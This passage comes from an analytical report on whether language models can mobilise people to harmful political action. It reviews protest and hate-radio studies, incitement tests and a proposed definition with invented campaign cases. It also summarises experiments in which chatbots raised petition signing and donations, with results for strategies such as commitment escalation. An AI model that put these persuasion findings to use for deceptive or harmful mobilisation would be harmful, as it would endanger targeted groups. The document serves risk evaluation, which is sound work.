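The news raised expectations among students who had underestimated how many people planned to march, but made them 2.1 points less likely to go, a borderline statistically significant result. It lowered expectations among students who had overestimated the number and made them 6.4 points more likely to go.

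These effects rest on small numbers, since the percentages imply that only 37 of the 1,234 students marched. Among students who had guessed too high, one of the 113 in the control group marched, compared with 18 of the 248 who heard the true figure. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, particularly because the effect reversed among students who had guessed too low, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

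The students also reported their own attendance. To check whether they answered frankly, Cantoni and colleagues used a list experiment, in which people report how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. Support for Hong Kong's independence was about the same as when they asked directly, but support for using violence in pursuit of political rights was about 39%, compared with 22% when they asked directly. It seems that students would admit to most opposition views, and so probably to having marched, but that many hid their approval of non-normative action such as violence.

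Good news for the movement may keep people at home for three reasons. A student who thinks the march will be large enough may free-ride and leave it to others. The students also thought that a larger march was more likely to provoke a crackdown. And marching in a small crowd signals commitment to one's friends more strongly. Cantoni and colleagues found some evidence for all three. They expect the result to hold mainly for long-running movements in places with some political freedom, where another march will follow next year. In a single uprising that will either topple a dictator or fail, a large crowd may be a reason to join. They also mention research from Chile, where students were more likely to protest when their peers did, although peers pass on news and practical details as well as expectations about turnout.

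The study also shows unusually clearly how far turnout can fall short of intentions. While 17% of students planned to march or thought they probably would, about 3% did. Some may have stayed away because the bookseller due to lead the march, whom the Chinese authorities had arrested, withdrew that morning because of threats to his safety.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

None of these researchers tried to turn one group against another. The best-known evidence on messages meant to do this comes from the Rwandan genocide of 1994, when the radio station RTLM called on Hutu listeners to attack the Tutsi minority. According to The Journalist's Resource, Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, said in 2004 that hate media had played an "instrumental role" in laying the groundwork for the genocide and had then taken part in it.

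Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, tried to measure that role by comparing villages. Rwanda's hills block radio signals in some places but not others, so otherwise similar villages could differ in how well they received the station. For each village, he counted the people local courts later prosecuted for violence. He attributes roughly 10% of the overall violence to the broadcasts, or about 51,000 perpetrators, including both militia members and ordinary civilians. Militia violence also rose in villages near those with reception, and this indirect effect was larger than the direct one.

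Scott Straus, a political scientist who had interviewed about two hundred convicted perpetrators, argued in 2007 that radio mattered less than most accounts claimed. RTLM's signal covered only part of the country, killing began early in some places outside its range, and the station's most violent broadcasts came after much of the killing had started. Perpetrators mostly told him that local leaders and groups of neighbours had recruited them in person, and that they had feared what would happen if they refused.

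The two positions are closer than they look. If the broadcasts account for 10% of the violence, the other 90% had other causes, and Straus accepted that radio had some influence at the margins. His points about range and timing are strong objections to the belief that radio set off the genocide, but weaker ones to the claim that it added to the killing where people could hear it.

A more direct challenge to the estimate is that it assumes people in villages with a better signal heard more of RTLM. It is hard to be confident of that without detailed knowledge of how rural Rwandans used radio at the time. If few of them listened, something else must explain the extra prosecutions, perhaps terrain that also made those villages easier for militias to reach. The figure of 51,000 is therefore best treated as one serious estimate of an effect whose size is still disputed.

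If the broadcasts did lead people to kill, they may have done so by helping them coordinate rather than by persuading anyone that the Tutsi deserved it. In an earlier version of the paper, Yanagizawa-Drott (2012) set out a model in which the media can also increase violence through coordination. A man who hears a public call to attack knows that others have heard it too, and may conclude that they will join in and that the authorities approve. Expecting more people to take part gave the students in Hong Kong a reason to stay at home, but someone deciding whether to join an attack that the state supports has no crackdown to fear and is safer in a larger group. A station that broadcast only times and meeting places might have had some of the same effect, and comparing villages by their radio reception cannot show how much.

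## When is the ability to mobilise people dangerous?

The radio station RTLM was clearly dangerous because it told its listeners to kill. Most appeals to a group's grievance are harder to judge, because the same story about a wrong can lead some people to vote and others to attack a hostel with petrol bombs. Human rights lawyers have developed tests for inflammatory speech, and psychologists have studied how people willing to march differ from people willing to use violence. A definition of dangerous mobilisation by language models can draw on both.

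### Tests for inflammatory speech

In the early 2000s Susan Benesch, a human rights lawyer, noticed that political leaders in many countries had used similar rhetoric in the months and years before mass violence. She later founded the Dangerous Speech Project, which defines dangerous speech as any expression that can make its audience more likely to commit or condone violence against members of another group. The definition includes condoning because even in large-scale violence, usually only a small minority kill, while many more people, often the killers' friends and relatives, approve.

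To judge whether a message is dangerous, the project's analysts consider its content, audience, social and historical context, speaker and medium. Only inflammatory content and a susceptible audience are always necessary, so even an anonymous leaflet can be dangerous.

Dangerous messages tend to share certain features, such as comparing people to vermin. One of the most common is "accusation in a mirror", accusing the enemy of planning what the speaker hopes to do to them. In November 1992, seventeen months before the Rwandan genocide, Léon Mugesera told a Hutu audience that their enemies wanted only to exterminate them. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Defusing Hate* (2016), a false rumour of a planned attack can make violence look like justified self-defence, even if the person spreading it does not intend violence.

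International law has a stricter test. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit the advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred when it incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The Rabat Plan of Action, which experts convened by the United Nations agreed on in Morocco in 2012, suggests when such speech should be a crime. OHCHR's *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"* (2022), a summary from the UN human rights office, lists six things for a court to examine:

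- the social and political context
- the speaker's standing with the audience
- the speaker's intent
- the content and form of the speech
- how far it reached, and whether the audience had the means to act on it
- how likely it was to lead to harm, and how soon

The speech has to meet the threshold on all six. Recklessness is not enough to show intent. The harm need not have happened, but there must have been a reasonable probability that the speech would lead people to act against the target group.

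The two tests define harm differently. The Dangerous Speech Project counts only physical violence, partly because it is easier to measure and people agree more on its definition. This leaves out discrimination and "doxing", the publication of someone's private details to harass or endanger them. The Rabat test covers discrimination and hostility as well as violence, but only against national, racial or religious groups.

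Neither test fits a language model very well. The Rabat test requires intent because it helps a court decide whether to punish someone. It is unclear whether a language model intends anything, but an evaluator does not need to know, since the aim is to find out what the model could do for a user with bad intentions. A model also has no standing in a community, although it can pose as someone who does, such as a neighbour or an army veteran. Both tests assess particular messages, whereas an evaluator has to assess everything a model could write and how well it would work. Even for a single message, the Dangerous Speech Project describes its verdicts as educated guesses about the likely effect.

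### Marching and violence

Evaluation would be much easier if people who march were already partway to violence, because a model's success with petitions would then be an early warning of its success with riots. The US State Department once described terrorist recruitment this way, as a "conveyor belt" that turns aggrieved people into sympathisers, then supporters, and finally members of terrorist networks.

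Moskalenko and McCauley (2009) tested the metaphor with two short scales in *Measuring Political Mobilization*. The activism scale measures people's willingness to join, fund or volunteer for an organisation that fights for their group's rights, or to travel an hour to a rally. The radicalism scale measures their willingness to keep supporting such an organisation if it sometimes broke the law or used violence, to join a protest that might turn violent, and to attack police whom they saw beating members of their group. Moskalenko and McCauley gave the scales to students in the United States and Ukraine and to a national sample of American adults, 349 of whom named a group they cared about.

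In all three surveys, the eight answers formed two related clusters rather than one, which suggests that radicalism is not only a more intense form of activism. Among the American adults, the activism and radicalism scales correlated at .39.

Of the 137 adults who said they were likely to take part in activism, 22 (16%) said they were also likely to take part in radical action, compared with eight of the other 212 (4%). This fourfold difference gives the conveyor belt theory some support. But five in six of the willing activists had no radical intentions, so a model that turned sympathisers into activists would not have turned most of them into radicals. Some people also seem to skip activism. Among the Ukrainian students, only five of the 12 with radical intentions on behalf of their country also had activist intentions.

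The radicalism scale is also broader than its name suggests. Many peaceful supporters of the American civil rights movement would have kept supporting an organisation that sometimes broke the law, and would have marched knowing that the march might turn violent. An evaluator who used the scale to measure danger would give these peaceful supporters a high score.

Different feelings also seem to motivate peaceful and violent action. Tausch, Becker and colleagues (2011) argue in *Explaining Radical Group Behaviour* that people feel anger towards someone whose behaviour they still hope to change. Contempt often develops after anger has achieved nothing, when people no longer want to reconcile. It also goes with seeing the other side as less than human, which removes some of the usual restraints on hurting them. The researchers therefore expected anger to go with normative action and contempt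 with non-normative action. They also expected non-normative action to appeal to people with little sense of group efficacy, who have lost hope that their group can succeed by accepted means.

They first surveyed 332 students in the German state of Hesse, where the introduction of tuition fees had led to protests that ranged from petitions to arson. The students rated how likely they were to take part in actions that others had already taken during the protests. The table shows how each feeling or belief was related to their answers, with the others held constant.

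| | Meetings, leaflets, demonstrations | Blockades and disruption | Arson and attacks on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger at the fees | Positive | Positive but weaker | None |
| Contempt for people who supported the fees | None | None | Positive |
| Group efficacy | Positive | Uncertain | Negative |

Hardly any students said they might commit violence, so the last column depends on few answers. But contempt was also associated with support for violence in surveys of 156 Muslim students in India and 466 Muslims in Britain. Among the British respondents, anger was associated mainly with willingness to protest peacefully, but also with support for violence against Western soldiers in Muslim countries, though not against civilians. Tausch and colleagues suggest that respondents may have seen attacks on soldiers as a legitimate part of war.

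None of the three surveys measured actual violence. In India, respondents reported whether they understood, sympathised with or supported some groups' reasons or decisions to use violence, "even though I do not condone the violence itself". The surveys also cannot show whether contempt and hopelessness came before support for violence. As Tausch and colleagues acknowledge, people who already favour violence may tell themselves that the enemy is contemptible and that nothing else will work.

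A larger body of evidence confirms part of this pattern. In a 2021 synthesis, Agostini and van Zomeren compared studies of non-violent action with studies whose measures included violence.

| Belief | Correlation with non-violent action | Correlation with action that included violence |
|---|---|---|
| Group identification | .41 | .26 |
| Perceived injustice | .37 | .29 |
| Group efficacy | .37 | .31 |

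Group identification accounts for about 17% of the variation in non-violent action but only 7% of the variation in action that includes violence. For perceived injustice, the figures are 14% and 8%. The figures for violence come from only 21 to 25 effects each, compared with more than 200 for non-violent action, and some of the studies behind them asked about peaceful and violent actions together.

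Tausch and colleagues found that people with less faith in their group's efficacy were more inclined to violence, whereas the synthesis found the opposite. The mixture of peaceful and violent actions may explain some of this conflict, and so may the fact that Tausch and colleagues held anger and contempt constant. They also suggest that a person may think his group as a whole is weak but believe that a militant faction within it is strong. If so, a recruiter for the faction would want to destroy people's faith in ordinary politics and raise their faith in the faction, and a general question about efficacy would not distinguish these two kinds of faith. The link between contempt and violence is therefore better supported than the link between hopelessness and violence.

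A model's success with petitions is some evidence that it could also mobilise people to violence, because the correlations with violence are well above zero. This evidence is too weak to replace a separate measure of harmful mobilisation. A model that made people angry and hopeful might collect thousands of signatures but have much less success in recruiting for an attack. Another model might collect no signatures because it made people contemptuous and convinced them that petitions were useless, and it could be far more dangerous.

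### A proposed definition

None of these tests was designed to measure the ability of a language model, so the following definition is a new proposal and not an established standard:

A language model's ability to mobilise people is dangerous if two conditions hold. First, the model can use a group grievance to get people to seriously harm others' safety or basic rights, or to take action that requires significant sacrifice while deceived about the facts or about who is behind the appeal. Second, it can do this more effectively or on a larger scale than a skilled human organiser.

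An evaluator could look for six markers. Some matter more than others, so a case with four markers is not necessarily worse than one with three.

The most important factor is whether people are mobilised to do something that seriously harms others or themselves. Serious harm to others includes violence, threats, harassment that drives people from their homes, and shutting people out of housing or work because of their religion. It does not include lost sales, a blocked road or embarrassment, which are ordinary effects of protest. The law and those who enforce it are unreliable guides to what is harmful. Alabama prosecuted leaders of the Montgomery bus boycott under a law against boycotts, while the authorities in Rwanda encouraged the 1994 genocide. Harm to participants, such as losing a job or going to prison, counts only if someone has deceived them, because adults are entitled to take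 risks for a cause.

One form of deception is an invented or distorted grievance, where a central claim is false and the organiser knows it or could easily find out. One-sided or emotional language is not enough to count as deception, since nearly all leaflets use it. A true grievance does not excuse serious harm. The Dangerous Speech Project notes that dangerous speech can be equally effective whether it is true or false.

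Hidden sponsorship is another form of deception, in which the organiser conceals from recruits whose interests the campaign serves. Hiding one's identity from the police is different. In the Lebanese experiment, many people would sign a petition for political reform only if their names stayed off it, and a dissident may have equally good reasons to organise under a false name. Whether the concealment is deceptive in this sense depends on whether recruits would still take part if they knew who was behind the campaign.

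Blaming an outgroup, a group the audience does not belong to, is only a warning sign, because almost every group grievance blames somebody. An appeal that blames everyone who shares a religion for what a few of them did is more dangerous than one that blames a company for its own decisions, because it is much closer to contempt and gives a crowd many more targets.

The remaining markers concern how much difference the model makes. It matters whether the model has a larger effect than a skilled human organiser, because anyone with money can already hire an organiser. A fair comparison would give the model and the organiser the same information about the audience and the same time with each person.

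Scale can make a model dangerous even if it recruits a smaller share of the people it talks to than a human does. Suppose an organiser talks to 200 people and recruits 10% of them, while a model talks to 1,000,000 people and recruits 0.1% (all invented figures). The organiser has 20 recruits and the model has 1,000. This advantage depends on the model reaching a million people willing to talk to it, which is often difficult.

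The number of recruits that makes an ability dangerous depends on what they do. Fifty extra signatures on a petition would hardly matter, but that many extra arsonists would cause severe harm. The definition therefore sets no minimum number of recruits, and companies that set risk thresholds for their models would need a separate threshold for each kind of harm.

### Three invented cases

A model that could bring out twice as many people as a skilled organiser and run campaigns in a hundred towns at once would meet the last part of the definition. Whether it meets the rest depends on what its campaigns encourage people to do and how they encourage it.

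In the first campaign, a tenants' union uses the model openly. The heating in a block of flats has been broken all winter, and the landlord has ignored every complaint. The model tells the tenants that together they can force him to repair it, and asks them to withhold their rent in a way that local law allows.

The second campaign begins with a false report that asylum seekers from a hostel have attacked a local girl. The model, posing as several worried parents, asks people to gather outside the hostel that evening to protect their children. A political group is secretly paying for the campaign.

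In the third case, a local party openly uses the model to campaign against a religious minority whose new prayer hall really has made parking difficult. The model gives supporters the addresses of families in the minority and asks them to send messages every day until the families move away.

| Marker | Rent strike | Fabricated attack | Harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blamed party | A landlord, for his own conduct | Asylum seekers in general | A religious minority |
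| Grievance | True | Invented | True |
| Sponsor | Open | Hidden | Open |
| Action requested | Withholding rent | Gathering at a hostel | Daily messages to people's homes |
| Harm to others | Lost income | Likely threats or violence | Families driven from their homes |
| Dangerous under the definition? | No | Yes | Yes |

The rent strike is not dangerous, however good the model is at organising it. The landlord loses money, but he can end the strike by repairing the heating. It would be dangerous if a property developer were secretly paying for the campaign to bankrupt the landlord and demolish the block. The tenants would then be risking eviction to help someone who planned to evict them, even if all the campaign's claims about the heating were true.

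An evaluator who looked only at the action requested could easily miss the fabricated attack, because a gathering is usually lawful. The danger comes from sending a frightened and angry crowd to a building full of the people it blames. Something similar happened in Britain in summer 2024, after a knife attack in Southport killed three girls. False claims that the attacker was an asylum seeker who had arrived by small boat helped fuel riots across the country, according to LBC's *Oversight Board overturns Facebook decision to leave up posts about summer riots*. The attack was real and only the claims about the attacker were false, which is why the marker covers distorted grievances as well as invented ones.

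Meta's *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024) describes a Facebook post from the time of the riots that called for more mosques to be smashed. Meta, which owns Facebook, at first left up this post and two others that contained images probably made with AI. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, overruled the company on all three in its *Multiple Case Decision*. The board thought that Meta's guidance to its reviewers ignored how images work. People were evidently already using AI to make material in support of the riots, though none of this shows that the AI images led anyone to take part.

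The existing tests differ most over the harassment campaign. It falls outside the Dangerous Speech Project's definition unless it also makes physical violence more likely. It might meet the Rabat threshold, since it incites hostility towards a religious group, but only if a court found all six parts met. Under the proposed definition it is dangerous because it aims to drive people out of their homes, and neither the party's openness nor the truth about the parking changes that.

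### Legitimate protest

Any measure of mobilising ability could be used against people with a just cause. A government that wanted to prevent protests could use it to learn which messages draw people to them. A cautious AI company might train its models to refuse anything that resembles organising, which would deny help to tenants' unions as well as rioters.

This fear is realistic because at least one government already treats mobilisation itself as the threat. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) downloaded millions of posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors could read them, then checked which had disappeared. They identified 87 sudden bursts of discussion and sorted them by the event that caused each one. They then compared the share of posts censors removed during each burst with the share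 removed on the same topic at other times.

For events that could cause collective action, such as a riot or the arrest of a known organiser, the share of posts removed rose by an average of 27 percentage points. It fell by one point when people were discussing government policy and by four points for other news. Even scathing criticism of the state did not make a post more likely to be removed. When an event could lead to collective action, the censors removed posts that supported the government as well as posts that attacked it.

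King and colleagues could not observe what people were too afraid to write, or what automatic filters blocked before it appeared. Scholars also disagree about the censors' aims. *Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts the collective-action explanation with the view that the Communist Party suppresses news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The objection does not depend on which account is right, because a score for mobilising power would be useful to a censor under either.

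The Dangerous Speech Project reports that governments have also used laws against hateful speech to silence journalists, dissenters and minorities in countries including Hungary, India and Rwanda. OHCHR warns that vague laws let states persecute members of minorities while people guilty of real incitement go unpunished. Repression may also cause the violence it is meant to prevent. Moskalenko and McCauley argue that banning a group for its radical ideas, when it has broken no law, can look like a fresh injustice and push activists towards radicalism.

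The best reply is to judge a campaign by its means and targets, not its cause. The evaluator would ask whether the campaign deceives the people it recruits and whether it harms anyone's safety or basic rights, not whether the tenants deserve lower rents or the country should admit fewer asylum seekers.

The proposed definition would not cover some of the posts that the censors removed. Some of these posts supported Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner in Wenzhou whom the central government also supported. King and colleagues think the censors acted because he had a record of organising people, but that record would not count against him under the proposed definition. The censors also removed a false rumour that the iodine in salt protects people from radiation, which had caused a rush to buy salt after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan. The definition would not cover this rumour either,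 because it appealed to no group grievance and harmed nobody's basic rights.

Another example shows a weakness in the reply. The censors removed posts by people who were angry that battery factories had poisoned their children with lead. According to the posts, hospitals had refused to give patients their blood test results. If so, the parents could not have proved their grievance, and an evaluator who trusted only official information might have classed it as invented. A claim should therefore count as invented only when there is good evidence that it is false. Lack of proof is not enough, especially when the people accused control the evidence. The problem is smaller in an experiment where researchers write the story, because they know which parts they made up.

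Violence in a good cause, such as armed resistance to a genocidal government, is a harder case. If the standard ignores causes, a model that could recruit for the resistance counts as dangerous. That seems acceptable, because the definition concerns an ability, and the same model could presumably recruit for the government too.

A government could still take an evaluator's method, keep the part that measures turnout and discard the conditions about deception and harm. No definition can prevent this, but evaluators can report only how well a model does at harmful kinds of mobilisation and avoid publishing a general score for mobilising power. That would give determined censors less help, though it would not stop them. China's censors managed in 2011 largely by having people read posts one at a time.

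## Can language models get people to take political action?

A language model could mobilise people dangerously only if it could get them to act at all. The petition experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in April 2026 are the best evidence so far that models can do this. A short conversation led many people to sign petitions they would not otherwise have signed.

### Signatures, donations and clicks

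The researchers ran one experiment in September 2025 with 8,000 participants and another in March 2026 with 9,950. Some people took part in both. The petitions belonged to real organisations, including the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, Refugee Action and Save the Children. Signing also meant agreeing to receive updates from the organisation.

People who had talked with a persuading model were more likely to sign a petition than the control group, by 12.8 percentage points in September and 19.7 in March. The newer models used in March, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, may not explain the increase, because the researchers had also replaced two of the eight petitions with ones on more prominent issues and introduced new persuasion strategies. Both experiments used one set of instructions that asked the model to give facts about the issue. The effect of these instructions on signing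 rose from about 12 points to about 16, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The September experiment also tested whether people would give up money or effort. Each participant received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could donate any part of it to the organisation behind the petition. Those who had talked with a persuading model gave 8p more on average, or 4.9% of the bonus. Participants could then raise more money by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, at 3p a click. The same group made 2.3 more clicks, worth about 7p, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when a petition about child poverty was excluded.

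At the end, participants could leave the money with the organisation or switch it to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. The persuaded group was 11.3 points more likely to leave it there. In March, participants allocated 25p, and the persuaded group was 6.1 points more likely to choose the petition's organisation.

These outcomes are hard to compare because they use different scales. Still, the conversations had large effects on actions that required almost nothing of people, such as signing or leaving money where it was, and small effects on giving up money or doing a tedious task. Marching takes an afternoon and striking means losing a day's wages, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues describe the actions they measured as relatively low-cost. There is no good way to estimate from signatures how many people a model could bring to a picket line.

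The comparison with the control group also leaves some doubt about why people signed. Control participants chatted about a topic such as antibiotics and were then invited to sign a petition they had barely thought about. The others had spent several minutes discussing the petition with a chatbot that urged them to sign it. Some of the 19.7 points may therefore come from thinking about the subject, or from reluctance to refuse a direct request, rather than from the persuasiveness of what the model wrote. A control group that discussed the petition with a neutral chatbot would have helped to separate these explanations.

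The researchers compared their results with those of other randomised experiments on petition signing and found that their effects were similar to those of canvassers and direct messages, and often larger. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose. For face-to-face canvassing, they cite the Lebanese experiment, which varied whether people had to give their names but did not vary the appeal.

### Eight ways of asking

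In March, the researchers gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies, with about 1,000 participants for each. The table shows how much each strategy raised signing compared with the control group.

| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Rise in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Use any of the seven strategies below, as the conversation required | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
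| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to an explicit pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage, partly by presenting the issue as an injustice | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Encourage the person to see themselves as someone who acts on their values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Get the person to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
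| Impact efficacy | Give evidence of what individual actions achieve | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Information on the issue | Give facts and expert findings about the issue | 16.2 |

The 7.5-point gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance, but the combined strategy's 2.5-point lead over helping people to plan could be due to chance.

The choice of strategy mattered surprisingly little. The weakest of the eight had more than two thirds of the effect of the strongest, even though participants' ratings afterwards showed that most strategies had produced the experience they were meant to, such as outrage or a feeling of commitment. Different experiences may each lead people to sign, or most of the effect may have come from what all eight strategies had in common, which was several minutes of attention, a request and an easy way to comply. The second explanation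 would fit the survey at Three Mile Island, where many sympathisers stayed out of the local organisation because they had never heard of it or nobody had invited them.

None of the eight strategies appealed to group grievance, though three sound as if they might. One of these, identity labelling, invited people to see themselves as the kind of person who turns values into action, without asking them to identify with women, workers or any other group. Its closest parallel in the psychology of protest is the "inner obligation" of committed activists, but they acquire that obligation by belonging to a movement.

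The impact efficacy strategy also focused on the individual, since it concerned what one person's action could achieve. Hackenburg and colleagues cite van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears's 2008 synthesis as one source for this strategy, but that synthesis was about group efficacy.

Emotional activation came closest to invoking group grievance, because it included outrage and a story about injustice. But most of the petitions were about helping pigs, trees, asylum seekers or disabled children, so any outrage would mostly have been on behalf of others. A few petitions were about issues that could have been presented as wrongs done to the participant's own group. For example, a parent of three might have felt wronged by the two-child limit on benefits, and a supporter of a small party by the voting system. A model may have made this point in some conversations, but it wasn't instructed to under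 any strategy. The experiments therefore show that models can get people to act for a cause, but not whether invoking a group grievance would make them better or worse at it.

### Why opinion and action came apart

In September, the researchers tested 15 versions of the persuading model, combining five language models with three types of instruction. They calculated each version's average effects on support for the petition and on signing it. Across the versions, the correlation between the two effects was .05. Across the eight strategies in March, it was .18.

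Information seems to explain much of the difference between the effects on opinions and on signing. In September, asking the model to give facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for models given one of 200 randomly generated persuasion prompts. But the two kinds of prompt had nearly the same effect on signing, at 12 and 13 points. How much people said they had learned from a version correlated strongly with how much it changed opinions (.87), but not with how well it got signatures (−.15). In March, these correlations were .85 and −.16.

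Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who did. For example, someone who dislikes the idea of letting asylum seekers work may learn something and move from 2 to 4 on the seven-point scale, a large change, but still not sign. A supporter who starts at 7 cannot move up, but may simply never have got round to signing and need only a request. A version of the model that was especially good at persuading opponents would therefore score well on opinions but collect few extra signatures.

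Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether the two groups differed because strong supporters had no room to move up the scale, as in that example, and concluded that this did not account for the difference. However, the split between supporters and others came from exploratory analysis, so it deserves less confidence than the main effects.

The lack of a clear correlation between opinion scores and signatures is weaker evidence than it may first appear, because each experiment supplied very few data points. By the usual formula, a correlation of .05 across 15 versions is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −.5 and .5, and a correlation of .18 across eight strategies with one between about −.6 and .8. Even taken together, the two experiments cannot rule out a moderate positive correlation of about .5, but they do make it very unlikely that opinion scores could stand in for signatures.

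A correlation is also hard to detect because the effects on signing varied so little that chance variation could hide the real differences. In March, they ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 points, while the best strategy for changing opinions had more than ten times the effect of the worst (0.25 standard deviations against 0.02). In September, each version had only about 430 participants, so its effect on signing had a margin of error of roughly three to five points. If the versions truly differed by only a point or two, the experiment could hardly have detected any pattern.

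March provides a better test in this respect. A statistical check implies that about two thirds of the variation in signing between strategies was real rather than due to chance, but there were still only eight strategies.

The finding about information is better supported, because it comes from comparing large groups of people. In March, giving people facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. An evaluator who used an opinion survey to pick the most dangerous strategy could easily have picked the one that mobilised the fewest people.

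Opinions may still be related to action. The correlations compare versions of a model, not individuals, and the people whose support for a petition grew most may well have been the most likely to sign it. Conversations with a persuading model also raised both support and signing compared with the control group. An opinion survey would therefore have detected that the models were persuasive, but it would have been a poor way to find out which one was best at getting people to act.

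Chatbots designed to inform voters rather than persuade them to vote offer some further evidence. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built BallotBot, which answered Californians' questions about the referendums of November 2024. Compared with an ordinary digital voter guide, it helped people answer detailed questions and encouraged them to engage with political information, but it had no clear effect on whether they reported voting. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a similar guide, tested on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, whose users reported a stronger intention to vote. These two results may not conflict, since people often fail to act on their intentions.

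### Better than professional fundraisers?

The definition of dangerous mobilisation also includes whether a model is more effective than a skilled human organiser or works on a larger scale. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, comes closest to testing this comparison. The paper, first published in June and revised in November, compares language models with laypeople, champion debaters and professional canvassers.

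Most of that work concerned opinions on British policies, such as whether to keep the monarchy. The models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a scale from 0 to 100, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did. A final experiment measured donations. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, tried to persuade participants by text to donate to that charity. Other participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, and a control group had a conversation about something else. Nobody learned whether their partner was human. Each participant then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate.

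In the figures first reported, the model raised the average donation by 17.2p and the canvassers raised it by 6.4p. The November version reports that the model was more than three times as effective. That ratio is unreliable because the margin of error on the canvassers' 6.4p ran from zero to 12.8p, and dividing by a number that could be close to zero can give a very wide range of answers. The 10.8p difference between the two effects is much more certain, with a margin of error from 6.4p to 15.1p. The model persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave were more generous.

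The researchers attribute the models' advantage to how much information they provide. This seems to conflict with the April finding that information does little to change behaviour. Their evidence about opinions is good. A model typically made about 37 checkable factual claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited it to short messages at human speed, it made about 12, and its lead over debaters given extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved.

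But all of this comes from the conversations about policy. Nobody slowed the model down in the donation experiment, so we don't know whether its lead over the canvassers would have disappeared there too. The model's instructions were also different. They told it to explain what a donation would achieve, which is the impact-efficacy strategy from the petition experiments, rather than give many facts about child poverty. In March, impact efficacy had done somewhat better than facts about the issue at getting signatures, though by no more than 4.4 points. The fundraising result therefore doesn't prove that facts make people act. It is consistent with the earlier paper's result, which the later paper cites.

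Participants' ratings suggest another possible explanation. They rated the model above the canvassers on all seven of the persuasive mechanisms from the petition study, including the six its instructions had not mentioned. The gaps were largest for helping people form a plan and leading them step by step towards a commitment, which were also the two best single strategies for getting signatures. The model may have done these things unprompted and they may have worked, but people who enjoyed the conversation may also have given the model high marks for everything.

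Earlier evidence on what makes people give is thin. According to *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), a 2019 study of 252 charity conversations tested ten strategies and found that only "donation information" was associated with giving. The study did not correct for running ten tests, so even if none of the strategies made any difference, there was about a 40% chance that at least one would appear to be associated with giving.

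A fundraiser is also an imperfect substitute for an organiser. Canvassers may do better face to face than by text, and these canvassers were talking to strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the models may not have the same advantage over people whom the audience already knows and trusts, like those who did the organising in Montgomery's churches. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they could detect no remaining effect on how much participants donated. That hardly matters for a single demonstration, but it does for a movement that needs people to keep coming back.

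### Written appeals

A model that only writes the appeal has a much smaller advantage. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed Americans six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer research charities, three written by GPT-4.5 and three by people. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. The human writers were students and graduates trained in behavioural science in one experiment (658 participants) and members of the public competing for a $10 prize in the other (642 participants).

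In the first experiment, the average post by the model received 14.2% of the bonus, compared with 12.7% for the average human post. In the second, the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%. Both differences were statistically significant, but they amount to between an eighth and a third of a cent per post.

The experiments also cannot show that the model made anyone more generous. Everyone saw all six posts on one page and had a fixed sum to divide, so a better post could gain at the expense of another, and there was no comparison group without an appeal. The experiments are best read as a comparison of written appeals, in which the model narrowly beat people who were not professional fundraisers.

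Caffier and colleagues also tested posts tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity. This is about as close as any of these studies came to addressing people as members of a group. Tailored posts raised more than general ones only in the experiment where human writers addressed people like themselves (13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1%). Posts tailored to a different kind of person from the reader did no better than general ones in either experiment. A shared background may help an appeal slightly, but none of these posts included a claim that anyone had wronged the reader's group.

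### Outside paid experiments

Participants in the petition and donation experiments were paid to take part, so they gave the model several minutes of attention, which a campaigner would struggle to get. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in both papers that this would be difficult to reproduce elsewhere. Ordinary campaign messages achieve far less. Political texts raise turnout only slightly, according to Northeastern's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects in studies have not appeared in the real world at all. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment that also found little effect, though it measured opinions rather than action.

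In 2023 the website Change.org introduced a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. The tool reached users in the United States, Britain and Canada ten weeks before it reached Australia, which allowed a direct test of its effect on petitions. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) uses 1.5 million petitions to compare changes in those three countries with changes in Australia, where earlier trends had been similar.

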